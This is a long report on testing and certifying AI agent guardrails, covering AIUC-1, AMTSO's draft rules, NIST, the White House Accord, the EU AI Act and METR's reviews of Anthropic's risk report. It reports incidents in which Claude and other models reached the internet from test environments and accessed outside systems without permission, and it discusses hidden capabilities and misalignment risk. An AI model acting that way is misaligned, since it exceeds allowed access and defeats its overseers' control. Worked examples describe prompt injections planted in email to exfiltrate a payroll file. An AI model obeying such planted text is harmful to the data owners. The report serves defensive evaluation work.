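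There seem to be no published attack success rates for certified agents, and no public count of agents that failed or that AIUC refused to certify. Mindgard notes that AIUC has not published what happens after a failed quarterly test, such as how long the vendor has to fix the problem. There also seem to be no publicly reported incidents involving certified agents, but this is weak evidence that certification works, because there are few such agents and most of their certificates are recent.

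### Paperwork, known attacks and updates

AIUC-1 goes further than the main alternatives in testing what an agent does. SOC 2, a common audit report on how service companies protect data, does not cover risks specific to agents, and ISO 42001 certifies how a company manages its AI. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, praises AIUC-1 for building on such frameworks and adding the controls they lack. AIUC also tests the assembled agent. It told the Financial Stability Board that assessing the underlying model alone cannot show whether a particular agent is under proper control.

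AIUC-1 still leaves room for checkbox compliance. The two requirements in its society domain concern misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For both, the main evidence is test results from the company that developed the underlying model. A vendor could collect these results without testing its own agent, even if it had added tools that made misuse easier.

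Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who teaches at the SANS Institute, goes further in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, warning that documents alone can satisfy controls in both the safety and society domains. His warning seems right for society but too harsh for safety, where three of the 12 requirements call for outside tests every quarter.

The standard also sets no maximum attack success rate. One certified agent might resist 99% of attacks and another 80%, unless AIUC applies a pass mark that isn't in the text. Vendors can choose whether to measure how often their input filters block legitimate requests. A company could therefore buy a certified agent whose filter spoils many ordinary tasks, as some filters did in Nasr and colleagues' experiments, and find out only after its employees started using it.

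AIUC has not specified the details that determine whether vendors can build to the test. The standard calls for "structured red-teaming" and prompt injection tests, but it does not require a hidden test set or attackers who revise their attacks after seeing how the guardrail responds. Suppose AIUC finds 40 emails that get past the office assistant's classifier, and the vendor retrains the classifier on those 40. The classifier would get a perfect score on a retest with the same emails, even if a reworded version of each one still got through. The human testers Mindgard describes might catch this, depending on how long they had and whether they tried new wording.

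AIUC-1 does best on certification lag. In January 2026 AIUC added controls for voice agents, which were spreading quickly, and Mindgard reports that the same revision changed dozens of requirements. But the July 2026 release still suggests the 2023 edition of NIST's attack classification as an example, although AIUC cites the 2025 edition elsewhere in the same submission.

Quarterly tests also leave gaps when the agent changes between them. AIUC advised banks to reassess an agent after a change to its model, prompts, tools or permissions. Under AIUC-1, the vendor decides which changes need formal approval, tests them internally and appoints the person who approves them. The vendor can therefore install an urgent fix without waiting for a laboratory, which largely avoids the patching dilemma of FIPS 140. But if the vendor replaces the model the day after a quarterly test, customers may have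 to rely on the vendor's own checks for three months.

### One company in several roles

Zeltser's first objection is that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products count as agents and which of those to certify. It can also decide which tools and data the assessment includes. The July 2026 requirements still contain no definition. A week after releasing them, AIUC proposed that the Financial Stability Board's glossary define an AI agent roughly as software that pursues a goal someone else has set and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy.

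Adding that definition to AIUC-1 would have limited benefit. The office assistant is clearly an agent under any definition, but its vendor could still submit a version that reads email but lacks the file tool. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results.

The vendor also chooses its auditor. Besides Schellman, the candidates include Sensiba and the British standards company BSI (unrelated to the German agency with the same initials). Zeltser worries that auditors will compete for repeat business by promising a fast and easy audit, as some have done for SOC 2. The same pressure weakens laboratories under Common Criteria, but here it affects less of the work. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* audits only operational controls. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, so a vendor that wants AIUC-1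 cannot choose a more lenient tester.

No independent body checks AIUC. A Common Criteria laboratory has to satisfy a government reviewer, whereas AIUC reviews the results of its own tests, and the auditors who examine the rest of the evidence need AIUC's accreditation. AIUC's staff also help vendors fix gaps before the tests. Catching faults early is useful, as it was in FIPS 140 laboratories, but the staff may then judge repairs they recommended, which could bias them towards concluding that the repairs worked.

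Zeltser considers this combination of roles the most serious problem. He cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that it creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC gains customers if companies find its standard attainable, and each certificate it issues creates a possible customer for its insurance. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings were too high. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that AIUC modelled its standard partly on the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies.

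AIUC has acknowledged part of this. It told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement, and that relying on a few assurance providers could cause "correlated false confidence". The last warning applies to AIUC itself, because if its scenarios miss a type of attack, every agent it certifies may be vulnerable to that attack.

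### Whether insurance would make AIUC a stricter tester

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to test properly, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. According to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025), the audit results determine whether a company can get a policy and at what price. A safer agent should therefore cost less to insure, and a lenient test would lead AIUC to charge too little for coverage.

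In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast interview whose host has invested in AIUC, the founders point to the fire insurer Benjamin Franklin set up in Philadelphia in 1752, when houses stood close together and fire spread easily. The insurer had to pay when a house burned down, so it wrote rules for safer building and sent inspectors to check that owners followed them. The founders also mention insurers who paid for safety tests of electrical products, and others who supported crash tests for cars.

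The comparison with fire insurance works only if the company that inspects also pays for fire losses. Mindgard, citing media reports, writes that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs the policies and sets the prices, but a partner such as Beazley, an established insurer, pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission on each policy, and possibly another if claims stay low.

To illustrate the incentive with invented figures, suppose AIUC sells 50 policies at $100,000 each. It keeps 15% of the premiums, or $750,000, and gets another 5%, or $250,000, if claims stay low. If a certified agent then leaks a customer's records and causes a $1 million claim, the insurer pays the claim and AIUC loses at most its $250,000 bonus. If a second agent causes another $1 million claim that year, AIUC's total loss is still at most $250,000.

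AIUC would have more to lose if its partner responded by ending the arrangement, because it could not sell policies without an insurer behind them. The insurer therefore has the strongest reason to demand strict tests. It can do so only if it sees and understands the detailed results. It also has easier ways to protect itself, such as raising the price, excluding certain losses or setting a low limit on payouts.

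A low limit weakens the incentive. If an office assistant leaks medical records and causes $20 million of harm, an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 million has little financial reason to care about the other $19 million. Neely suggests that a company considering an agent should ask who insures it and what the policy excludes. TBPN Digest reported in February 2026 that ElevenLabs had bought AIUC's first policy. The policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, but its limit does not seem to be public.

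Insurance is also sold separately from certification. If a certified company buys no policy, AIUC pays nothing when the company's agent fails, although AIUC's reputation may suffer. The founders' argument therefore applies only to insured agents, and buyers would need to ask whether the agent they want is insured.

Even an insurer that pays every claim in full needs to know which agents are likely to cause losses. Fire insurers could estimate their risk by counting past fires. Dattani acknowledges in the interview that insurers have little such data for AI, partly because the technology changes fast and partly because companies absorb many small losses without reporting them. AIUC instead uses the results of its adversarial tests to set prices.

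This is reasonable as a start, but the price then cannot be an independent check on the test. If the test overlooks a weakness, AIUC will set the price too low for the same reason, and nobody will notice until claims arrive. A test result is also hard to convert into an expected loss. If 5% of attacks on an agent succeed, it might cause no claims in a year or dozens, depending on how many people attack it and what it can access.

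Other proposals would put more of the insurer's money at risk. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers of the most advanced AI should have to carry liability insurance, so that insurers stand to lose their own capital if an assessment is wrong. Compulsory insurance would close the gap for uninsured agents, but a low coverage limit or a lack of claims data would still cause the same problems.

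Dattani also says that insurers do not want requirements to be too onerous, because they make money by selling more policies. He presents this as a healthy balance, since an insurer that is too lax will lose money on claims. But insurers collect premiums straight away, while claims may take years, and AIUC's first policy is less than a year old. Dattani recalls that when businesses first started claiming for computer failures and data leaks, insurers and customers spent years in court over which losses the policies covered.

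## AMTSO's draft rules for testing products that protect agents

AIUC-1 sets no maximum attack success rate. Even if it did, two testers could calculate different rates from the same results. They might disagree, for example, about whether to count an attack that would have failed without any guardrail. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include antivirus vendors and the laboratories that test their products, drafted rules on such questions in its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026).

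AMTSO (2026) describes the June draft as written "at speed" over a few months and invited public comments until 20 July. AMTSO's *Documents* page lists a version adopted on 2 September, which may change some of the June rules.

### Attacks that would have failed anyway

Under the draft, an attack normally counts only if it can do harm when the guardrail is absent or switched off. Testers therefore run every attack without the guardrail first. Otherwise, a useless guardrail could get a perfect score when paired with a model that resists known attacks by itself, such as GPT-5 Mini.

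AMTSO recommends repeating this baseline after the main test, because a model update or a broken server may have stopped an attack from working in the meantime. Testers should also check that ordinary tasks succeed without the guardrail. Otherwise they might blame the guardrail when the assistant fails a task it could never do.

A valid attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the guardrail. For example, the model may follow a planted instruction once and refuse it the next time. Testers record these refusals separately and credit the guardrail only if it demonstrably caused them. They also give it no credit if the assistant says an email looks suspicious but still sends the payroll file.

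Testers should prefer evidence they can observe over the vendor's account of what happened. They might keep a log of the assistant's tool calls, or have the attack send the file to a server they control, so they can see whether it arrived. Common Criteria evaluators have the same concern when they check that a device rejected a connection for the right reason. If the evidence is contradictory or missing, the tester records the result as inconclusive.

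### Detection, prevention and false positives

AMTSO's draft rules tell testers to count detection and prevention separately. A guardrail that logs an alert while the payroll file leaves the company has detected the attack but not prevented it. If testers combined the two, a vendor could advertise that its product "caught" 95% of attacks even if it logged most of them without stopping them.

A guardrail can prevent an attack at any stage. If it misses the hidden instruction in an email but blocks the outgoing payroll file, it gets full credit, because the company is just as safe as if the guardrail had caught the instruction. Testing only whether a product recognises malicious text would undervalue structural limits such as Progent's, which do not try to recognise it.

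False positives need separate tests and figures so that a vendor can't hide a high false positive rate inside an overall score. The draft suggests testing with legitimate tasks that look risky, such as an authorised bulk export of data to an approved internal address, or a summary of a web page that discusses security.

### Scoring a test of the office assistant

Suppose a laboratory tests a guardrail that examines every file the office assistant tries to send. It prepares 100 emails, each with a planted instruction to send out the payroll file. With the guardrail off, 20 of the attacks fail, so the laboratory excludes them. It then runs the other 80 with the guardrail on. The model refuses 30, the guardrail blocks 35, and 15 succeed.

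A careless laboratory could report 85% protection because the assistant was safe from 85 of 100 attacks. The table shows how much this figure depends on what the laboratory counts.

| What the laboratory counts | Result |
|---|---|
| All attacks that did no harm | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Valid attacks that did no harm | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Valid attacks that the guardrail blocked | 35 of 80 (44%) |
| Attacks the guardrail blocked, leaving out refusals | 35 of 50 (70%) |

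The 85% includes 20 attacks that never worked and 30 that the model refused. A customer who bought the guardrail because of this figure and used it with a less cautious model could get much less protection than expected.

Under AMTSO's rules, the laboratory would report 35 attacks prevented, 30 refused by the model and 15 successful. If the guardrail raised an alarm for five of the successful attacks but the file still went out, the laboratory would count those five as detected but not prevented, and the other ten as missed.

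The laboratory would report false positives separately. Suppose it also had the assistant send 200 files that employees were allowed to send, and the guardrail wrongly blocked 12, or 6%. A vendor could combine these with the 50 attacks that reached the guardrail and claim 223 correct decisions out of 250, or 89%, even though the guardrail let through 15 of the 50 attacks.

The model later refused 30 of the 80 valid attacks, all of which had succeeded in the baseline run. This guardrail could not have caused the refusals, because it acts only when the assistant tries to send something. They probably occurred because the model responds differently from one run to the next.

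Another type of guardrail might cause the model to refuse, for example by adding a warning to each email before the model reads it. The laboratory could check by running the 80 attacks again without the guardrail. If the model still refused about 30, the warnings probably made no difference. If it refused only five, the warnings probably caused most of the refusals, although the laboratory could not tell which ones.

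### Why one percentage can still mislead

The draft's first principle is that products that protect equally well should get the same score, however they work. Reporting only the share of valid attacks that the guardrail blocked would break this principle, because a guardrail that acts late would get no credit for attacks it might have stopped if the model had not refused them first.

If the guardrail in the example were instead a classifier that reads incoming email before the model does, and it blocked 56 of the 80 attacks, 24 would reach the model. If the model refused the same share as before (three in eight), it would refuse nine, and 15 would succeed.

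The company suffers 15 leaks with either product, but the classifier gets credit for stopping 56 of 80 attacks (70%) and the check on outgoing files for 35 (44%). The model refused 30 attacks before the check on outgoing files could stop them.

Publishing all the outcomes, as AMTSO asks, lets a careful reader work this out. A laboratory could make the comparison easier by also running the test with a simple program that always obeys instructions in place of the model. Both products would then face all 80 attacks, and at the rates in this example, each would block 56.

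### Repeated runs and the test environment

Because an agent can behave differently each time, AMTSO asks testers to repeat runs where this affects the result and to report how the outcomes varied. If the payroll file leaks in three runs out of ten, a laboratory that ran the attack once could have recorded either a success or a failure. Under the draft, testers choose the number of repetitions, but AMTSO asks for the margin of error, which helps readers judge whether a small difference between two products could be due to chance.

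Between independent runs, testers should normally reset the assistant's conversation, its memory and any files it has changed. Otherwise an instruction planted in one test could affect the next.

Some attacks work only if the tester doesn't reset everything. For example, an attacker might offer the assistant a harmless calendar tool and later change it to copy files. A guardrail may need a record of the original tool to detect the change. If the tester clears the guardrail's memory between these two steps, the tester should state in the report that the test did not cover the guardrail's ability to detect such changes.

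Under the draft, testers also document the model and its settings, the software that runs the agent, the guardrail's version and configuration, and the agent's tools, permissions and data. Customers need these details to compare the tested agent with their own. AMTSO warns that results may not apply even to the next release of the same model.

Reports should also explain whether the attacks came from the tester, published research or the vendors in the test. If one vendor supplied half of them, its product would probably do well because the vendor already knew those attacks. AMTSO therefore advises testers not to rely too heavily on any single vendor. Testers should keep the raw prompts and logs long enough for vendors to dispute a result and, where appropriate, for outsiders to verify it. Such records would have helped the researchers who tried to find out how the British card terminals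 had passed, but the draft does not require testers to publish them.

### Antivirus products tuned for the test

Antivirus laboratories learned that the product a vendor submits may differ from the one its customers use. In 2015 three of them, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, announced that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had sent them a version of its program with Bitdefender's detection engine switched on. In the version Qihoo offered customers in China, that engine was off by default and Qihoo's own was on. The laboratories said the version offered in China gave considerably less protection and was more likely to raise false alarms.

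They withdrew the awards they had given Qihoo that year. Days later they took similar action against Tencent, after finding that its products contained optimisations that improved test results but did little for ordinary users.

A laboratory can make such tricks harder by getting the product as a customer would and keeping the default settings. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) calls for the vendors' recommended defaults and allows the laboratory to buy the software if a vendor does not volunteer it. AMTSO's draft requires the report to state the product's version and configuration, so customers can compare them with their own, but it does not call for testers to obtain the product independently.

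Guardrails that run on the vendor's servers are harder to test than antivirus programs that a laboratory can download, because the vendor could recognise the laboratory's account and apply a stricter filter to it. To detect this, the laboratory could open a second account under another name, repeat some of the attacks and compare the results.

Vendors can also tune a product to the attacks used in a test. The testing company NSS Labs tries to prevent this by not giving vendors its attacks in advance. NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a cloud security service. The service blocked 4,807 of 4,873 malware samples and wrongly blocked 15 of 4,098 legitimate samples. NSS Labs published these counts alongside an overall score of 98.85%, so readers can see missed attacks and false positives separately.

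### What the draft leaves open

AMTSO sets no pass mark and offers no certificate for guardrails. A laboratory could follow every rule and report that a product blocked 5% of attacks. Reporting a score avoids a misleading yes or no, but buyers have to decide for themselves whether the score is good enough. AMTSO does certify some multiscanners, which check a file with several antivirus engines. It launched that certificate at its *Testing Town Hall July 2026* (2026), so it could conceivably add one for guardrails later.

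The draft doesn't set severity weights. Testers should label each attack's severity from low to critical and publish their criteria, but they may still count all attacks equally. A guardrail that stops nine low-severity attacks and misses one critical attack would then have a 90% block rate. AMTSO says future versions should address this.

The draft's most serious gap is that it does not require adaptive attacks or a hidden test set. It warns testers against attack collections that suit one vendor's design or one type of prompt injection, and it accepts published attacks as useful. A laboratory could therefore run AgentDojo's standard attacks, score them correctly and report a near-perfect result for a filter such as PIGuard, even though attackers who revise their wording often get past it.

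The draft's rules on human approval could also inflate scores, because they count asking the user for approval as a form of prevention. A guardrail that asks the employee to approve every outgoing file could therefore score as preventing every attack, even though a busy employee might approve the payroll file along with everything else. AMTSO partly addresses this by asking testers to separate automatic blocking from user approval and to describe whether the request gives the employee enough information to decide.

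### The vendors and laboratories behind the draft

Six of the draft's 14 named contributors work for companies that sell security products, three of them for Gen Digital, which owns Norton and Avast. Seven work for companies that run tests, and one is an individual member. Vendors know how their products work and can point out unfair tests, but they benefit from rules that make their products look good.

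The draft's scope rule probably suits vendors best. Testers should judge a product by its vendor's claims, so a guardrail that doesn't claim to inspect images loses no points for missing an instruction in a screenshot. This is reasonable for a specialised product, but it gives the vendor some of the control over scope that a security target gives under Common Criteria, and a buyer who sees only the score may not notice what the vendor left out. The rule on model refusals, though, makes many guardrails look worse, so vendors evidently did not get every rule that would have helped their sales.

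SecureIQLab, which employs one of the contributors, filed its own test plan with AMTSO in March, before the draft came out. The plan covers products that filter what goes into and out of AI applications, with 24 attack scenarios and eight for false positives. It leaves out standalone firewalls for agents and includes only one scenario specifically about an AI system with too much freedom to act.

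Its scoring also combines detection and prevention into one number. A product gets 100% for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for blocking it without a useful log, 25% for only logging it, and nothing for missing it. Suppose one guardrail blocks all 100 attacks but logs none, and another blocks and logs 70 and only logs the other 30. The second scores higher, 77.5% to 75%, even though it lets 30 attacks succeed. A company worried about its payroll file would want the first one, and AMTSO's separate counts would clearly show that it blocked more attacks.

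SecureIQLab's business arrangements are better than those of a laboratory that works for one vendor. It says it funds the test itself and chooses which products to consider, starting with a list of 18. A vendor can't withdraw merely because its product did badly. However, SecureIQLab sells vendors the right to use the results in their marketing. Vendors with good results are more likely to buy, so the laboratory has some reason to produce favorable ones. It planned to publish the results in July 2026, but none seem to be public.

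AMTSO's separate protocol standard requires testers to disclose their funding and any material conflicts of interest, and AMTSO reports on whether they complied. These reports can show that a laboratory treated the vendors fairly, but a fair test may still use attacks that are too easy.

### The NSS Labs papers

In March 2026 NSS Labs published two papers on AI security, written with F5, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. They are mainly about what buyers should demand, whereas AMTSO's draft is about how to score a test. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the papers call for tests that are independent, adversarial and close to real use. They cover attacks in the input, sensitive data in the output, the actions of agents, and what happens when a guardrail fails or comes under stress. They also advise buyers to ask vendors how a guardrail was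 tested, who tested it and under what conditions.

Knowles also reports a claim that many companies' AI systems fail basic adversarial tests, but gives no figures. The advice is sensible whether or not the claim is true, because a company that asks who ran a test is less likely to mistake a vendor's own results for an independent evaluation.

Everyone involved in the papers stands to gain from the advice. F5 sells a guardrail product, which is on SecureIQLab's list, and AWS and Microsoft offer guardrails with their cloud services. In F5's *Setting the standard* (2026), the company's director of AI product marketing calls the work "not a vendor pitch". The same article calls guardrails "the core of AI security", a claim that could help F5 sell its product.

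NSS Labs stands to gain from selling tests. Within days of the papers' release, it named Keysight, which makes testing equipment, as the main partner in a new programme for testing guardrails. The test method NSS Labs released in April covers eight areas, including prompt injection, data leaks and agents' use of tools.

NSS Labs promises hundreds of thousands of attack variations and says vendors will not see all the test cases beforehand. This secrecy makes it harder for vendors to build their products to the test, a practice AMTSO's draft does little to prevent. But even a very large hidden set cannot replace adaptive attacks, because it may contain many versions of the same few ideas. NSS Labs also tests each product only on the features its vendor has publicly documented, much as AMTSO does, and does not intend to name a single winner.

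### Talos and continuous testing

Cisco's threat research group, Talos, made a broader proposal on 1 December 2026. *The times, they are a-changing* (Liles, 2026) argues that independent testing of security products in general should become continuous, because AI agents let attackers find and exploit flaws faster and with less expertise. Testers would adapt their attacks, check whether vendors' fixes work, and measure how quickly a product responds to and contains an attack.

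Continuous testing would address two things that AMTSO leaves to the tester: how often to test and whether to adapt the attacks. But it costs more than a single test because it needs skilled testers all year. If vendors pay for it, they may favour the laboratory that asks for less. Liles says that both the cost and the question of which methods work need further research.

Cisco has competing interests in independent testing. Its *Security for the Agentic Era* advertises guardrails that protect agents in real time, so testers might one day grade Cisco's products. But a large company can afford constant testing more easily than a small competitor can.

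Cisco also offers its own testing tool, Agent Validation. If an agent reports that it has visited a web address, the tool requires proof. Cisco says the tool confirms a finding only when the agent's answer matches both what the surrounding software recorded and a separate signal from outside. AMTSO prefers observable evidence for the same reason. But the tool runs a fixed set of tests chosen by Cisco's researchers, so a customer who used it to check an agent behind Cisco's guardrail would rely on Cisco for both the protection and the attacks.

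## Official standards and outside audits in the United States and Europe

AMTSO, AIUC and the testing laboratories are private, and vendors choose whether to use them. Governments have also begun to write standards and audit rules for AI, but as of December 2026 most of these concern the companies that develop the most advanced models. Neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have an official test, like NIAP's for firewalls, of how well a guardrail protects a deployed agent.

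### "Super intelligence" in US documents

In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, officials said the new name reflected an emphasis on innovation and security. That July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said NIST should focus on standards and measurements and consider standardising evaluations later.

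On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". AI developers typically use the term for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. In government documents it now covers ordinary AI as well. NIST's landing page for its AI work, *Super intelligence* (2017), is far older than the order, but NIST revised it the day after the order.

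A NIST document about "agentic SI systems" is therefore about agents like the office assistant. Some agencies still write "AI", so anyone searching for official guidance needs to try both terms.

### NIST's work on standards for agents

In February 2026 NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative to help industry develop technical standards and open protocols for agents. The law firm Pillsbury expected the work to cover security controls, identity and permissions, cooperation between agents from different vendors, and testing methods. NIST's guidance is not binding, but Pillsbury says it often influences what buyers and regulators demand. A NIST test method for guardrails could therefore become a condition of sale without any new law.

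NIST does not seem to have published such a method yet. In January, CAISI asked companies which security risks are unique to agents, which defences work, and how to test and monitor agents in real use. MeriTalk reports that the request covered only agents whose actions cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", and excluded ordinary chatbots. The office assistant would be covered, because nobody can reliably recall an email it has sent.

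CAISI also asked about models that cause harm without any attacker, for example by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. A check on outgoing files can stop the assistant from sending the payroll file, whether the cause is a stranger's email or the model's own mistake. A classifier that looks for planted instructions in incoming email can help only when the cause is an email. A test that consists entirely of prompt injections would not reveal this difference.

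NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has also released a concept paper on using existing identity standards to authenticate agents and define what they may do. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a related NIST series, followed on 27 October.

If the AI office assistant logs in as the employee, it can open everything the employee can, and the records will show that the employee sent the payroll file. If it has its own account, the company can give it fewer permissions and see what it did. A laboratory could check those permissions with a conformance test that tries to open the payroll folder from the assistant's account. The assistant may still follow a stranger's instructions after logging in correctly.

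### What the November taxonomy adds

On 9 November 2026, NIST released the draft attack classification by Hamin and four co-authors. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and the corresponding defences. A new index of these attacks lets other documents refer to individual entries. NIST intends the draft to inform later standards and practice guides. The draft is still open for comment, so a final version is unlikely before 2027.

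A shared index would make test reports easier to compare. Suppose two laboratories each report that a guardrail blocked 95% of prompt injections. One put all its injections in emails, and the other also used shared documents and calendar invitations. If both listed the index entries they had covered, a buyer would see that the second test was broader. AIUC-1 already suggests an older edition of NIST's classification as an example, so a new edition could reach commercial certificates fairly quickly.

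A list of attack types still leaves the laboratory to write the attacks, decide what counts as success and choose how long to keep trying. A vendor could also claim full coverage after running one easy attack for each type.

The co-authors come from NIST, Northeastern University, the UK AI Security Institute and ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents certified under AIUC-1. ElevenLabs therefore has a commercial interest in later standards that build on the draft, much as vendors do in the protection profiles they help write.

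### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the day of the naming order. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight for the most advanced models. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

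The accord had no deadlines until December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that each company agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and must also announce by then how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by then.

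A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards the auditor will apply. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The audit covers a developer's controls over its models, including some protections around agents the developer runs. It does not cover a customer's office assistant, which uses tools and permissions the customer chose. The developer hires the auditor, and the reported terms do not require publication of the findings. Under Common Criteria, a certification body reviews the laboratory's work, but the reported terms of this audit do not provide for a government body to review the auditor's work.

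The auditor's job is also vaguely defined. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls work. The White House's December statement describes the task as "to monitor model safety", which could mean anything from reading the company's reports to attacking its models.

If each company writes its own "minimum internal standards", they will have the same weakness as a security target that a vendor fills with easy claims. For example, one developer might promise to review 1% of its agents' actions and another to review all of them, and both auditors could truthfully conclude that the control was working. The companies did agree to meet regularly to establish shared standards, which would reduce this problem if the standards were specific.

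The accord is not legally binding. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted, however, that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

Even so, the audits could catch serious faults. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The accord specifically calls on companies to prevent such incidents. An auditor could test for this fault by trying to reach the internet from inside a test environment. The result would be much easier to judge than a claim that a model is safe.

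### Annual audits in Illinois

An Illinois law will require large developers of advanced AI models to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The duty falls on the company that develops the model. It would not cover a small vendor that sells an email classifier or a business that connects the office assistant to its payroll system. An audit might reveal poor safety practices at the developer of the assistant's model, but a buyer would still not know whether the classifier examines shared documents or whether the assistant can copy files into a supplier's folder. A developer might also release several models between annual audits.

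### The EU's AI Act and ETSI's standard

European law requires adversarial testing of some AI models, but not of the agents built from them. Under Article 55 of the AI Act (2024), developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. Companies that signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) also agreed to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when they cannot find a qualified one. The developer chooses the evaluator. The detailed results go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

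Article 15 is more relevant to guardrails because it applies to whole AI systems. A "high-risk" system must withstand outsiders' attempts to exploit its vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. Choosing between job applicants would make the office assistant high-risk, but sending price lists would not. For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses the system itself, without an outside laboratory. Most high-risk systems must be listed in a public database, but the provider does not have to put its test results there.

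Article 15 sets a goal and leaves the technical detail to a standard. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still drafting that standard, prEN 18282, in late 2025. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, the law presumes that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The drafting committee could therefore largely decide whether providers must test against adaptive attacks or only against a fixed list of attacks.

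The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them because the standards were behind schedule. For uses such as hiring, the proposed delay could last until December 2027.

ETSI, another European standards body, finished a separate standard, EN 304 223, sooner. It grew out of a British government code of practice and sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, from design to disposal. Developers who follow it must test a system's security before release, and it recommends independent testers. But the standard is voluntary, lets the company choose the tester, and sets no maximum attack success rate. A company could therefore meet the testing requirement by running downloaded prompts for an afternoon or adaptive attacks for a week.

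### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Some outside reviews of AI developers have already taken place, and they show how much depends on what the reviewer may see and publish. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of the nonprofit METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing goals the developer did not intend.

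Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this conclusion on several claims. Anthropic's models probably lack strong abilities that they hide from testers, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and the company's safeguards would probably prevent many of the remaining kinds of catastrophic harm. These safeguards include sandboxes, classifiers that block actions, and automated monitoring of the agents Anthropic uses internally. METR was therefore partly reviewing evidence about guardrails.

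The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but they did not attack the safeguards or inspect the monitoring themselves. A Common Criteria certification body also works largely from someone else's report, but an outside laboratory writes that report, whereas Anthropic, the company under review, wrote this one.

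Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. The reviewers based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the models' training. That reason for confidence will weaken as the models improve, even if the safeguards stay the same.

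The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The banking industry's secrecy about its card terminals prevented outsiders from correcting their view of the terminals in the same way.

The reviewers could not confirm that the models were free of dangerous misalignment. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The second doubt is more serious for anyone relying on the report, because a "low risk" result is very weak evidence if the method would have produced it even if the risk were high.

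### More access, less published evidence

METR had much better access for two assessments it published on 5 November. Anthropic gave it a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data. One of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the risks from models that can do AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

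Readers could check less of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the companion to that review, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

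METR could publish everything it wrote in the October review, but it had seen much less than it did for the November assessment. A reader of the November assessment has to trust METR's judgement, much as a buyer of a certified firewall has to trust a laboratory's confidential report. The disclosed redactions at least help show the reader where that trust is needed.

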